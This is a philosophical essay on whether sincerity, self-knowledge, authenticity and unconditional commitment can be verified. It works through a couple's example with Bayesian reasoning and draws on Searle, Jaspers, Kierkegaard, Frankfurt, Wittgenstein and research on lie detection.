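# Can Sincerity and Inner Commitment Be Verified, by Others or by Oneself?

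## What is to be verified, and by whom

A person is sincere when what they express matches what they believe they think, feel or intend. People depend on sincerity whenever they accept a promise or an apology, yet they cannot directly observe another person's intentions. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and judges have studied how far other evidence can make up for this. Their answers vary a good deal with what someone wants to verify and who does the verifying.

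Anna and Ben have lived together for some years. Ben's doctors have just told him that he has a chronic illness that will probably get worse slowly. Anna tells him, "I will stay with you whatever happens." Ben wants to know whether he can believe her, and so does his sister, who is considering moving closer. Lying awake that night, Anna may also wonder whether she can believe what she said.

### Four claims in one sentence

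Anyone who fully accepts what Anna says believes four things about her. She is not lying (sincerity). She is right about her own mind, and has not talked herself into a false belief about it against the evidence she has (no self-deception). Her resolve is her own and not a product of pressure or a role (authenticity). She would keep that resolve whatever hardship or loss it brought (unconditionality). Small changes to the story would make some of these true and others false, though they are easy to treat as one when all four are true.

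A useful example of lying is one in which Anna's resolve to stay with Ben is real, but she lies about something related to it. She is giving up a post abroad to stay with him, and she tells him she does so gladly. She knows she resents it, but she would stay anyway, by her own choice and no matter what. Ben has a reliable partner who has just lied to him about what she feels. A cruder example, in which Anna has already decided to leave in the spring and says she will stay only to get through the evening, is less useful because it leaves no resolve that could be authentic or unconditional.

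In a second case, Anna is still resentful but believes her own denial. She snaps at Ben whenever the post comes up, and when friends remark on it she waves them off, because she cannot bear to think of herself as grudging. She is no longer lying but is wrong about her own mind, and she has a motive for being wrong. (This case also has a cruder version, in which she looks at flats for one person, explains it away each time, and has no real resolve behind her honest words.) *Sincerity and Authenticity*, by the critic Lionel Trilling (1972), quotes lines in which Matthew Arnold separates what we say we feel, what we think we feel, and what we "feel indeed". A lie is a mismatch between the first two, and self-deception is a mismatch between the last two.

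Anna's commitment can be inauthentic even when she is honest and clear-sighted about it. Suppose that everyone in her family stays with their partner. On the day of the diagnosis, her mother rang to say how lucky Ben was to have her, and by the end of the call Anna had resolved to stay without ever considering whether to. She intends to stay, knows that she does, and would hold out through any hardship, perhaps more stubbornly because she never thought about it. It still seems odd to call the resolve hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authenticity* (2014) describes an authentic person as someone who acts on motives that are her own and that express who she really is, though theories of authenticity disagree about what it takes for a motive to express this. Trilling mentions Sartre's example of a waiter who sees himself as a waiter and not as a human being, and who finds his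 fulfilment in acting the part. Anna may be playing the loyal partner in the same way.

Last, suppose Anna is honest, understands herself and makes up her own mind entirely, but her commitment has a limit. If the illness made Ben violent towards their daughter, she would take the girl and leave. This has never occurred to her, so she is neither hiding it nor ignoring evidence of it. Her words commit her to more than she is resolved to do. Unconditionality, a theme of the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, differs from the other things Ben wants to know because it concerns what Anna would do in circumstances that have not arisen, most of which never will.

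On Trilling's account, English has separate words for sincerity and authenticity partly because Europeans came to want them at different times. Sincerity, the "congruence between avowal and actual feeling", became a prominent moral ideal in the sixteenth century, when people began to move between classes and dissembling could be useful. Its motto is Polonius's advice in *Hamlet* that if you are true to yourself, you cannot be false to anyone. Being true to oneself was a means to dealing honestly with others, and Trilling thinks this undid the ideal, because someone who is honest for the sake of a good reputation is already playing the role of the sincere person. He finds the turn in Diderot's dialogue *Rameau's Nephew*, whose hero flatters the rich for his dinner, mocks himself for it, and claims that everyone in society, up to the king, performs a pantomime. Hegel preferred this divided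 man to the respectable one who converses with him, because the nephew had at least broken with unthinking service to society. Rousseau added that society destroys our sense of our own being by making it depend on other people's opinion. Authenticity, being true to oneself for its own sake, took sincerity's place. Trilling traces the word to the museum, where experts test whether an object is what its owner claims. His evidence is mostly plays, novels and philosophy, which show what writers admired better than they show how people in general behaved. He concedes that agreement between speech and feeling must be as old as speech, but the distinction between sincerity and authenticity holds even if his dates are wrong.

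### What the words already express

The philosopher John Searle supplied the standard account of sincerity in speech. It is part of the theory of speech acts, the things people do in speaking, such as promising, ordering or apologising. Searle and Vanderveken (1985) hold in *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* that anyone who performs such an act expresses a state of mind. Promising to do something expresses an intention to do it, and stating something expresses a belief that it is true. Under the act's sincerity condition, it is sincere if the speaker really has the state she expresses and insincere if she does not. Taken literally, this condition counts the self-deceived Anna as insincere because she has no real resolve, whereas the definition at the head of this section counts her as sincere but mistaken. Philosophers have proposed rival definitions for this reason.

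Anna never used the word "promise", and her sentence could also be a prediction or a plain report of her plans, but the setting makes a promise the most likely reading. *What is a Speech Act by John Searle*, a summary of one of his early papers, lists the rules for using the word. The speaker should use it only of her own future act, and only if the hearer would prefer that she do it, it is not obvious to both of them that she will do it anyway, and she intends to do it. Using the word also counts as taking on an obligation. A month earlier, before the diagnosis, it may have been obvious to both that Anna would stay, in which case the same words would have been a pleasantry. Now it is no longer obvious, so they can be a promise. According to Searle and Vanderveken, a promise to do something also commits the speaker to the assertion that she will do it. If Anna has promised, Ben can therefore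 ask both whether she intends to stay and whether she believes that she will.

Searle and Vanderveken distinguish a promise that comes into force only on a condition ("If it rains, I promise you I'll take my umbrella") from a promise made outright. Anna has promised outright, but she could also promise outright to stay only until Christmas. Her commitment is unconditional because she promised to stay "whatever happens", which is supposed to cover every circumstance. Even this promise must have a limit, because a person who promises presupposes that she is able to do what she promises, and Anna will not be able to stay if she dies first. The sensible reading is that she will stay whatever happens, so long as the choice is hers.

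Searle thought that even if Anna was lying when she promised Ben she would stay, she still made a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains this with two terms from J. L. Austin, who founded the theory. An attempted act "misfires" when it fails to come off, as when someone without authority tries to name a ship. An insincere promise is an "abuse", which means the speaker performs the act, but badly. *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?* disagrees and argues that without the intention there is no promise. The dispute affects who can verify the promise. On Searle's view, anyone in the room can testify that Anna promised, and only her intention is in doubt. If the intention is necessary for the promise, only Anna can know whether she made one. Searle's view also fits Ben's likely complaint better. If Anna leaves, he will say she broke her promise, without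 first asking whether she meant it.

Suppose now that Ben looks doubtful and Anna adds, "I really mean it." Her promise already expressed the intention to stay. That is why, as Searle and Vanderveken point out, it is paradoxical to say "I promise to come but I do not intend to come", because the speaker both expresses an intention and denies having it. With "I really mean it" Anna expresses the same intention again, at most more strongly, as someone who begs expresses a stronger desire than someone who merely asks. But people can express a state more strongly than they have it, or without having it at all. Ben also has only Anna's word that she really means it, and if he trusts her enough to accept that, he already trusted her enough to accept the promise.

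Suppose Ben thinks it four times as likely that Anna means it as that she does not. By Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising odds in the light of evidence, her extra words multiply those odds by a ratio, which is the chance that a sincere speaker would add them divided by the chance that an insincere one would. Both kinds of speaker want Ben to believe them and can easily add the words, so the two chances are probably close and the odds stay near four to one. The odds could even fall. If six in ten sincere speakers and nine in ten insincere ones add the phrase (the numbers are invented), the ratio is two thirds, and Ben's confidence should fall from 80 per cent to about 73. Trilling noticed a similar effect in ordinary usage, where "I sincerely believe" has less weight than "I believe".

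The phrase does have honest uses. Ben can learn from it that Anna was making a promise and not just saying something kind, though not whether she intends to keep it. And if he knows from years of watching her that she has only ever said it when it was true, that record should make him more confident when she says it.

### Three positions and three standards

Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, observes that promising while denying the intention is odd only in the first person and only at the time of speaking. Ben's sister can say, "Anna promised, but she doesn't intend to stay." Anna can say next year, "I promised, but I did not really intend to," but she cannot say the equivalent while promising. So when Ben most wants to know whether she intends to stay, he cannot expect her to admit, as part of promising, that she doesn't. Anyone trying to find out has to use other evidence,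 and what is available depends on who is looking.

Ben's sister is an observer. She can watch what Anna does, ask people who knew her earlier, and compare her with others who have made such promises. She was not present for most of what happened between Anna and Ben, and she may misread what she does see.

Ben, the person addressed, has years of private evidence and can question Anna directly. Unlike his sister, he can also release Anna from her promise, since the person who receives a promise can allow the speaker to take it back, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Her obligation to him would then end, though her resolve might not. His weakness as a judge is that he badly wants the answer to be yes. Almost everyone who receives a promise has a similar reason to believe it, because a promise is supposed to be something the hearer wants.

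Anna, the agent, has what philosophers call first-person authority, the presumption that people are right about their own present states of mind. If she says tonight that she intends to stay, the burden of proof is on anyone who disagrees. Ben also wants to know what she will do in ten years and where her intention came from. The presumption does not cover what she will do, and it probably does not cover where the intention came from.

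Verification means establishing a claim by evidence, and it comes in degrees. The lowest standard, some evidence, requires a fact that would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. If Anna asked her employer for shorter hours, her request would meet this standard for the claim that she intends to stay.

A higher standard is having enough evidence to act on, and how much is enough depends on the decision. Let G be what Ben gains by relying on Anna if she stays, and L what he loses by relying on her if she does not. If p is the probability that she stays, relying on her is worth it when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p is greater than L/(G + L). Suppose Ben is thinking of giving up a place in a good care home that he could not get back, and he would lose four times as much by being wrong as he would gain by being right. He should then want p to be above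 80 per cent. If he is only deciding whether to tell his sister not to fly over this weekend, and he would lose a quarter as much by being wrong as he would gain by being right, p only needs to be above 20 per cent.

Proof is evidence that leaves no way for the claim to be false. People often ask for it in matters of the heart, but proof of an inner state may be impossible. Trilling describes an early case of this problem among the Calvinist preachers of seventeenth-century England, who spoke against the powerful on the strength of a private conviction of enlightenment. They could never prove that they had this conviction, but they could make it more probable. Trilling connects this with the rise of autobiography in England at the time. A writer described the events of his religious life so that readers would conclude that a man so true to himself could not be false to them.

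## Whether an unconditional commitment can be shown from outside

The Calvinist preachers could collect incidents that made their private conviction more probable. Ben's problem is harder, because Anna said "whatever happens" and no list of incidents covers everything that could happen. Jaspers (1971) discussed commitments like hers in one of the twelve radio talks reissued as *Einführung in die Philosophie*, and concluded that nobody can demonstrate one. He also made the stronger claim that anything a person could demonstrate would, for that reason, not be unconditional. There is a good argument for the weaker claim, but the stronger one needs premises that Jaspers only partly supplies, and it seems to use one word in two senses.

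### What Jaspers means by unconditional

Jaspers's talk "Die unbedingte Forderung" appeared as "The Unconditional Imperative" in the English translation, *Way to Wisdom* (1951). Jaspers says that people act unconditionally in love, in struggle and when they take on great tasks. They are then acting on something to which their whole life is subordinate. Usually the person's life becomes the material of a love or a loyalty, and the commitment leads to death only in exceptional situations. Someone without such a commitment always puts staying alive first, whatever they must give up for it.

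Some commitments that look unconditional have a hidden condition. Jaspers's example is people who risk their lives in a common struggle. At first they do so out of trust in one another, but often they come to do it at the command of an authority they believe in, which spares them uncertainty and the need to examine the matter themselves. They seem ready to die for this authority, but Jaspers thinks they are counting on it to succeed, because they hoped to live through their obedience. When it loses its power, their belief collapses and leaves a devastating emptiness. Nobody could have seen the condition while the authority was winning. The Anna who made up her mind during her mother's telephone call may be in this position. If her mother left her father next year, Ben might discover that Anna's resolve had depended on the family's example.

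Jaspers considers Socrates perhaps the purest case of unconditional commitment. Socrates made no concession to his judges, passed up a chance to escape, and died cheerfully, without indignation, hatred or any need to be in the right. Jaspers also includes Thomas More, whom Henry VIII executed for refusing to accept him as head of the Church. He has doubts about many other martyrs. He thinks a death is impure if the person uses it to bear witness to a cause, and more so if he had an urge to die anyway, perhaps in supposed imitation of Christ. An observer would have trouble telling these cases apart, because a man who wants people to see him die well goes to the scaffold just as More did, and tries harder to look like a martyr.

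Jaspers then characterises the unconditional in three theses. The first is that it is a resolve which becomes clear to a person through reflection and with which he is identical. Moods, inborn character, passion and the will to live don't qualify, because even a very energetic mood can suddenly give out, character can change, and passion and the will to live are unreliable, however overpowering they are at the time. Someone who has made this resolve is free and yet cannot do otherwise, which Jaspers attributes to a "transcendent ground" (roughly, God).

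Jaspers's second thesis is that an unconditional resolve is real only in the faith of the person who acts on it and for the faith of someone who sees it in him. Historical evidence can point to such a resolve but can't prove it. He argues that anything that could be demonstrated would be only a powerful force, fanaticism, savagery or madness. In his example of love, one can always doubt whether a person's love is more than inclination, rapture, habit and keeping to a contract, and in general discussion the sceptic is more convincing.

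The third thesis is that the unconditional is timeless, although people acquire it within time, by overcoming something. They never possess it securely. Someone who has seemed to possess it for years can betray it in a moment, and someone whose past seems to have ruined him can start again.

### Kierkegaard's tax collector and the fruits of love

The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard had raised the same difficulty a century earlier in *Fear and Trembling*, which describes two kinds of knight. The knight of infinite resignation has given up what he loves most and accepted the loss. The knight of faith has given it up too, but he believes, absurdly, that he will get it back in this life. Resigned knights are easy to recognise by their gliding, confident gait. They resemble dancers who leap well but wobble for an instant on landing, whereas the knight of faith lands without wobbling. The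 book's narrator imagines being introduced to a knight of faith, jumps back and exclaims, "Why, he looks like a tax-collector!" He examines the man from head to toe for a glance or a sad smile that would give away the infinite. The man sings heartily in church, enjoys the new omnibuses, and walks home convinced that his wife has roasted him a calf's head, though they have no money for one. When she hasn't, he doesn't mind. The narrator admits that he has searched for years without finding one reliable example, and adds that for all he knows every second man may be one.

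The same book describes two states of mind that could lie behind one act. God has told Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on Mount Moriah, and the narrator imagines himself in Abraham's place. He would have brought the knife and arrived on time, but he would have given Isaac up for lost as soon as he mounted his horse, whereas Abraham believed all the way up the mountain that God would not take the boy. A servant following behind could hardly have told the difference. It would have become visible only when God let Isaac live. Abraham was glad to have him back, while the narrator, having given up hope, would have been embarrassed. The narrator says Abraham's gladness proves that he had not merely resigned himself. So Kierkegaard allows that a hidden state can have a visible effect, though in this story the effect depends on an event that no observer could arrange.

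Kierkegaard (2004), in *Kjerlighedens Gjerninger* (*Works of Love*, 1847), begins with the saying in Luke's Gospel that we know each tree by its own fruit. He holds that love comes from a hidden place in a person, which retreats from anyone who pushes in to find it, and he thinks it wrong to pry there. But he also thinks love needs to make itself known, and that even people who conceal an unhappy love for the other person's sake show it by some other fruit. He compares words to leaves, which are an uncertain sign of love, because the same word can be dependable from one speaker and mean nothing definite from another, and sometimes we recognise a deceiver by his fine phrases. Fruits can mislead as well, since a poisonous one may look almost the same as a wholesome one and taste better. A man who swears that he cannot live without his beloved may be in love with himself. Kierkegaard also denies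 that any single deed, even the best, proves that the person who does it loves, because everything depends on how he does it.

The two books are less opposed than they look. Watching the tax collector for an afternoon reveals nothing about his commitment, and seeing a tree in leaf reveals little about whether it will bear fruit. But someone who has identified a tree by its leaves can return in the fruiting season and find that it bears nothing. Ben can therefore expect to learn little about Anna's commitment from studying her on the night of the diagnosis, and a good deal more from watching what she does over some years.

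Kierkegaard also warns that a person so afraid of deception that he believes only what he can see would first have to give up believing in love. He would then be deceived in another way, by missing something true. For Ben's decision about the care home, this makes the gain from trusting Anna so large that even a small probability that she is sincere should be enough. This may be a reason for Ben to trust her, but it is not evidence that she is sincere, because the same reasoning would apply if she were an impostor.

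### The argument in four premises

Neither Jaspers nor Kierkegaard sets out step by step why conduct cannot prove an unconditional commitment. The argument they need is probably this:

1. An unconditional commitment covers every circumstance in which the person could have to choose.
2. An observer sees her in only a few of these circumstances, and most of those are mild.
3. Whatever acts the observer has seen, some conditional commitment or some other motive would have produced the same ones.
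4. An act supports one explanation over another only if it was more likely on the first than on the second.

It follows that no record of acts proves that a commitment is unconditional.

The first premise is true by definition. Death is only one circumstance, so people who die for their commitments don't refute the second, even though they seem to have passed the hardest test there is. Anna might find it easier to die for Ben in a fire than to live with his bad temper for thirty years, and someone who saw her die for him would learn little about whether she could have done that. People can also die for reasons that have nothing to do with their supposed commitment, as Jaspers's suspect martyrs did.

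The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Anna would make the same hospital visits out of habit, pity, pride or fear of what her mother would say, and she would make them if she had resolved to stay only up to a certain point. The objection that every general claim goes beyond its evidence in this way misses a difference between the cases. Engineers have heated only some of the world's steel bars, but they can reasonably expect the next one to expand because the untested bars resemble the tested ones in the respects that matter. Anna's untested circumstances differ from the tested ones in how hard it would be to stay, which is what matters here. Ten nights in a hospital chair are a good reason to expect her there on the eleventh, but a poor reason to expect her to stay if Ben's illness changes him into someone she dislikes. Jaspers, following Kant, calls goodness that lasts only while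 it is easy a luxury of happy circumstances.

The fourth premise is Bayes's rule again, which keeps the conclusion modest. Some motives are much more likely than others to produce a given act, so a record of acts can rule out many rival motives without ruling out all of them.

### Three hypotheses about Anna

Suppose Ben's sister has three hypotheses about Anna's commitment (the numbers are invented). She gives a probability of 0.4 to its being unconditional and 0.4 to its being weakly conditional, so that Anna will stay only while staying is fairly easy. She gives the remaining 0.2 to its being conditional on something that will never be tested in Anna's life. In that case, Anna would leave if Ben became violent towards their daughter, but he never does.

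Anna passes every easy trial, such as a cancelled holiday, under all three hypotheses. In a hard trial, such as a year in which Ben cannot be alone and is unkind to her, she has a 20 per cent chance of staying if her commitment is weakly conditional. Under the other two hypotheses, she always stays.

Easy trials then change nothing. All three hypotheses predicted that Anna would give up the holiday, so when she does, the sister's probabilities stay where they were, and they would stay there after fifty cancelled holidays. Hard trials do change them. If Anna has passed *n* hard trials, the probability that her commitment is unconditional is

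$$P(\text{unconditional}) = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.2^{\,n}}$$

| Hard trials passed | Unconditional | Weakly conditional | Limit beyond any trial met | Chance of passing another hard trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| No upper bound | approaches 0.67 | approaches 0 | approaches 0.33 | approaches 1 |

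The first hard trial raises the sister's confidence in an unconditional commitment the most, because it nearly rules out the weakly conditional hypothesis. Later trials can add little. She began by thinking an unconditional commitment twice as likely as one with a distant limit, and both hypotheses predict every pass she sees, so she will go on thinking it twice as likely however long she watches. Her confidence cannot rise above 0.67, and that ceiling depends entirely on her starting probabilities. If she had given only 0.05 to the distant limit and 0.55 to the weakly conditional hypothesis, the ceiling would be 0.89. Two people can therefore watch the same marriage for forty years, agree about everything that happened in it, and still disagree about whether the commitment was unconditional.

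Ben does much better if he asks only whether Anna would get through another year like the last one. He should give up the place in the care home only if the chance that she stays is above 80 per cent. Before any hard trial, the chance that she would get through one is 68 per cent, which is too low. After she has passed one, the chance that she would get through another is 91 per cent. That is enough for him to act on if he needs her to stay only through another such year, although the chance that she would stay whatever happens is still only 59 per cent.

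The example understates the evidence from ordinary life because it assumes that a weakly conditional Anna never fails an easy trial. If she had a one-in-a-thousand chance of walking out each day, a thousand uneventful days would raise the probability of an unconditional commitment from 0.40 to about 0.54, nearly as much as one hard trial does. This calculation treats the days as independent, which they surely aren't, so the true effect is probably smaller. An observer also has to know that a trial was hard for Anna, and the theory of costly signals addresses that problem.

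Besides observing trials, the sister could ask Anna, "What if he hurt your daughter?" If Anna thinks for a moment and says that she would take the girl and go, the sister has learnt that the commitment is conditional, which she could not have learnt from forty years of passed trials. If Anna said that she would stay, that would be weaker evidence of an unconditional commitment, since it is easy to say.

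### What a breach shows

Anna has passed every trial so far. In this example, failing one hard trial would refute the unconditional hypothesis, because an unconditionally committed Anna always stays. Kierkegaard seems to treat a breach the same way. He tells of a young man who loves a princess, cannot have her, and believes that he has made the movement of infinite resignation, after which nothing she does should disturb him. Then she marries a prince, and he is devastated. "Thereby he knew that he had not made the movement rightly", Kierkegaard writes. The man himself discovered that the resignation had been missing from the start.

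Under Jaspers's third thesis, the person may instead have betrayed a real commitment. In *The Perennial Scope of Philosophy*, Jaspers recalls the apostle Peter, who denied three times that he knew Jesus because he was afraid of the executioners. Christians could tell this story about one of their holiest men because they thought everyone was capable of despair and guilt. A stranger in the courtyard would have concluded that Peter had never been very loyal. Jaspers's other examples include Seneca, who made clever efforts to save himself before he faced Nero's order to die with composure, and the philosopher Giordano Bruno, who half gave way before he held out to the stake. An observer who saw only their earlier conduct would have dismissed them too. Jaspers calls such people real guides because they had weaknesses and failed at times, as everyone does.

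An unconditional commitment is one that no cost is *meant* to cancel, so it can still be betrayed. The example can allow for this by giving Anna a 5 per cent chance of failing any hard trial even if her commitment is unconditional or has a distant limit. If she fails the first trial, the probability that her commitment was unconditional drops from 0.40 to about 0.06. If she passes two and fails the third, it is about 0.45, slightly higher than at the start, because a weakly conditional Anna would be very unlikely to pass the first two. An early breach therefore suggests that the commitment was never there, while a breach after she has passed hard trials can more reasonably count as a betrayal.

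Someone who explains every breach as a betrayal of a real commitment can go on believing in any commitment, whatever happens. If unconditionally committed people fail hard trials as often as weakly committed people do, then neither passing nor failing a trial is evidence of whether a commitment is unconditional. So anyone who says that Anna was unconditionally committed to Ben and then let him down should also accept that such lapses are rare.

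### From "not provable" to "not unconditional"

So far, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that conduct can provide good evidence of an unconditional commitment but can never prove it. Jaspers could accept this, since he calls historical proofs "pointers". His judgement of Socrates even depends on such evidence. Someone who stays in prison when he could leave is not clinging to life, and someone who dies without anger is probably not dying out of spite.

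But he also says that whatever one can show is for that very reason not unconditional. If "show" means "prove to be unconditional", this only restates the weaker conclusion that nobody can prove a commitment unconditional, and it applies to no actual commitment. If "show" covers what people can see of a commitment, the claim implies that Socrates's visible steadfastness counts against his commitment being unconditional. That does not follow from the argument. His steadfastness falls short of proof, but an unconditional commitment could still have produced it.

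Jaspers's main defence is that what we know is always conditioned, and that as long as we can give the grounds and aims of what we do, we remain among conditioned things. *The Perennial Scope of Philosophy* compares Bruno with Galileo. The Inquisition demanded a retraction from both. Galileo retracted his theory that the earth moves, which did not make it any less true. Bruno would not retract the propositions he thought essential, and he died for them. Jaspers says that a truth like Galileo's is valid for everyone but not absolute, because it depends on finite premises and methods, and that dying for it would be unfitting. He says a truth like Bruno's is absolute but stands only if a person lives by it.

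This defence depends on what "conditioned" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Jaspers* traces his term "the unconditioned" to Kant, who described how reason looks for the condition on which a thing depends, then for the condition of that condition, in search of something that depends on nothing. In this sense, anything that rests on causes or premises is conditioned. Ben, however, calls Anna's commitment conditional if there is some circumstance in which she would drop it. A finding can be conditioned in Kant's sense and still be about something unconditional in Ben's. Euclid's proof, for example, rests on premises and has a finite number of steps, yet it shows that there are infinitely many primes. Similarly, a historian's conclusion that Bruno would never have given in rests on fallible records, but that does not make his resolve any weaker. The comparison with Galileo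 does not help Jaspers here, because it concerns the truths the two men defended. How firmly each man held out is a fact about him that anyone can investigate.

His remark about martyrs gives him a better defence. Someone who keeps a commitment in order to show it has a further purpose, and might stop if the audience left. That is a good reason to discount staged demonstrations, but not commitments that other people merely happen to see. If Ben's sister comes downstairs at three in the morning and finds Anna changing the sheets, being seen does not make Anna's commitment conditional.

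Jaspers could also say that a resolve which nothing can move will always look like fanaticism from outside. This is partly right. A woman who let her daughter come to harm to keep her word to Ben would have shown the limitless resolve he asked about, and most people would be horrified. Jaspers would not call that resolve unconditional, because he thinks the unconditional has to be good and in the end consists in love. An observer would then have to verify that Anna's commitment is good as well as strong, and trials of endurance test only its strength. But there is evidence of its goodness too. Jaspers describes fanatics as people who feel certain of God's will and do not hear how many meanings it can have, whereas an unconditional resolve has passed through reflection. Other people can find out, though they may be mistaken, whether someone listens to objections and whether she can say what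 matters to her about staying.

### Frankfurt and the limits of the will

Jaspers uses a transcendent ground to explain how a person can be free and still unable to do otherwise. In his essay "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982), Harry Frankfurt starts from much the same experience, which he calls volitional necessity, and explains it without such a ground. A person who cares enough about something may find that he cannot bring himself to act against it, although he has the strength and the opportunity. Frankfurt's example is Martin Luther, who was physically able to recant but declared, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Frankfurt contrasts such a person with an addict, whose craving can overpower him while he fights it. Luther does not want to be free of the constraint, so the necessity comes from his own will.

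In another essay, Frankfurt describes a mother who concludes that it would be best to give up her child for adoption and decides to do so. When the moment comes, she finds that she cannot. She has not changed her mind about what is best. She has come up against a limit of her will that she may not have known about. This suggests a kind of evidence that the three hypotheses about Anna left out. Suppose that Ben's sister sees Anna pack a bag after a bad week, stand in the hall with her coat on, and then go back upstairs and unpack, though nobody has asked her to stay. A casual observer might put this down as wavering. On Frankfurt's account it may be better evidence than a year in which Anna never thought of leaving, because she tried to leave and could not bring herself to do it. (She may also have been tired, or had nowhere to go, and the sister would need to rule that out.)

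The four premises still apply to Frankfurt's account. Someone who could not leave this week might be able to leave in worse circumstances, so the ceiling stays at 0.67. But his account removes the reason for thinking that a commitment that others can detect must be counterfeit. If an unconditional commitment is a fact about what a person can bring herself to do, her conduct is evidence of it, just as it is evidence of her courage or patience.

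Jaspers would probably reply that Frankfurt has described only how someone happens to be made, which Jaspers's first thesis excludes. Frankfurt accepts that people can stop caring, and when they do, the necessity goes too. Anna's love for Ben therefore keeps her commitment in existence, but that does not make it a hidden condition of her resolve. Saying "I will stay for as long as I love you" would add such a condition. Anna makes no such reservation if her love for Ben makes her unable to leave, even though that love could die. Jaspers needs the same distinction, because he grants that the person closest to us can fall ill, go mad or die at any time, yet he does not conclude that everyone's loyalty is conditional on good health.

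Ben might not find the distinction much comfort. He wants to know whether Anna will be there in ten years, and he loses as much if her love dies as if she had reserved the right to go. Jaspers can offer him no firmer guarantee, because on his account Anna could betray even a resolve with a transcendent ground at any moment, and would have to win her certainty again as her situation changed. The transcendent ground also makes no difference that an observer could detect. Jaspers himself says that, by the standard of what people can prove, it is as if nothing were there. The sister on the stairs who watches Anna unpack has the same reasons to expect her to stay next year whether Frankfurt or Jaspers is right about the source of her inability to leave.

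## What face, voice and wording reveal

Ben's sister may feel that she did not need to see Anna unpack. Suppose she saw how Anna looked at Ben while making her promise, and has been certain ever since that Anna meant it. A cousin standing beside her saw the same look and is not certain, and the sister can't say what the cousin missed.

Towards the end of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein observes that people with normal sight generally agree about colours, and that there are tests for colour-blindness, but that there is no such agreement about whether an expression of feeling is genuine. One person may be sure that a man is not pretending, yet be unable to convince someone who is unsure. Wittgenstein asks whether the unsure person must have made a mistake in reasoning or observation, and leaves the question open.

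Wittgenstein thinks some people judge sincerity better than others, and that their predictions generally turn out better. Some people can learn to do this from experience, though not from a course, and an experienced person can help by giving them the right tip now and then. There are rules, but they don't form a system, and only experienced people can apply them correctly. A good judge relies partly on what Wittgenstein calls "imponderable evidence", which includes subtleties of glance, gesture and tone. He says he may be able to tell a genuine loving look from a pretended one without being able to describe the difference, although a very talented painter might be able to paint it.

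In Wittgenstein's view, this does not excuse the sister from defending her opinion. He says that imponderable evidence about the chemical structure of a substance would still have to be confirmed by consequences that people can weigh. In the same way, documents may confirm an expert's feeling that a painting is genuine. The sister's certainty is therefore useful to Ben only if people who judge as she does tend to be right.

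In ordinary life, it is hard to find out whether a judgment of sincerity was right. If Anna stays, her sister will conclude that she read Anna's face correctly, though Anna may have stayed out of habit. If Anna leaves after six years, her sister can say that Anna meant it at the time. The psychologist Paul Ekman argues that people are bad at spotting lies partly because they get poor feedback on their errors. This is also a reason to doubt that experience teaches people as much as Wittgenstein supposed. A fair test needs a way of knowing who was sincere that doesn't depend on anyone's impression, and enough speakers to show that a successful judge was not just lucky.

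### Judging strangers

Psychologists avoid the feedback problem by arranging in advance who will lie. Hartwig and Bond describe the usual experiment in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011). Students talk about their attitudes or something they have seen or done, and some of them lie. Other students watch the recordings and say who was lying.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 reports of experiments in which a total of 24,483 people judged whether 4,435 speakers were lying or telling the truth. A typical judge saw 16 statements of just under a minute each, and in most experiments half of the statements were lies. On average the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent they could have achieved by guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe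 what they heard.

With so many judges, there is little doubt that people do slightly better than chance. Bond and DePaulo add that, relative to the differences between judges, the effect is larger than about 60 per cent of those in other areas of social psychology. Ben, however, needs to know how much somebody's impression of Anna should change his mind. A stranger believes sincere speakers 61 per cent of the time and liars 53 per cent of the time, so a sincere speaker is about 1.15 times as likely to be believed. If Ben is 80 per cent confident that Anna means it, hearing that a stranger believed her should raise his confidence to about 82 per cent, and hearing that the stranger thought she was lying should lower it to about 77.

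The average could hide a few excellent judges, and Wittgenstein claimed only that some people have the skill. Bond and DePaulo checked for such judges too. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, individual scores clustered near 54 per cent, and the best, at about 75 per cent, were no better than the luckiest guessers would get. Someone guessing on 16 statements has nearly a 4 per cent chance of getting at least 12 right. In a group of 41 judges, a typical size, one or two will usually score that high by guessing alone. Experienced judges also did no better than inexperienced ones.

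This counts against anyone who claims to read strangers, but Ben's sister can say that she never claimed to. Bond and DePaulo left out experiments in which the judge already knew the speaker. They also left out judgements of a speaker's feelings, even those the speaker was trying to hide, and Wittgenstein's remarks are about feelings. He observes that one person can be a complete enigma to another, as we learn in a country with strange traditions even if we have mastered the language, but Ben's sister has had years to get used to Anna.

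There is some evidence that familiarity helps. In experiments that compared the two conditions, judges who had encountered a speaker before were right about 56 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for judges who had not. Across all the experiments, though, judges were also somewhat more inclined to believe a familiar speaker. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people are reluctant to imply that someone familiar is a liar. Years of Anna's company may have taught the sister much more than a short recording could, but they may also have made her more willing to believe Anna.

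### Words and things that can be checked

Bond and DePaulo also compared judges who could see the speaker with judges who could only hear or read the words. Those who watched silent video were right 50.5 per cent of the time, practically the same as guessing. Those who only listened were right 53 per cent of the time, and those who both watched and listened 54 per cent. Judges who read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video, and not significantly worse than those who heard the speaker. Few experiments used transcripts, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit from hearing the voice. Still, most of what helped the judges seems to have been in the words, with little in the glances and gestures that Wittgenstein mentions.

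Faces may even mislead. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. Bond and DePaulo think that most people picture a liar as tormented by guilt and fear of exposure, and disbelieve anyone who looks that way, whatever the reason. American courts nonetheless tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanour.

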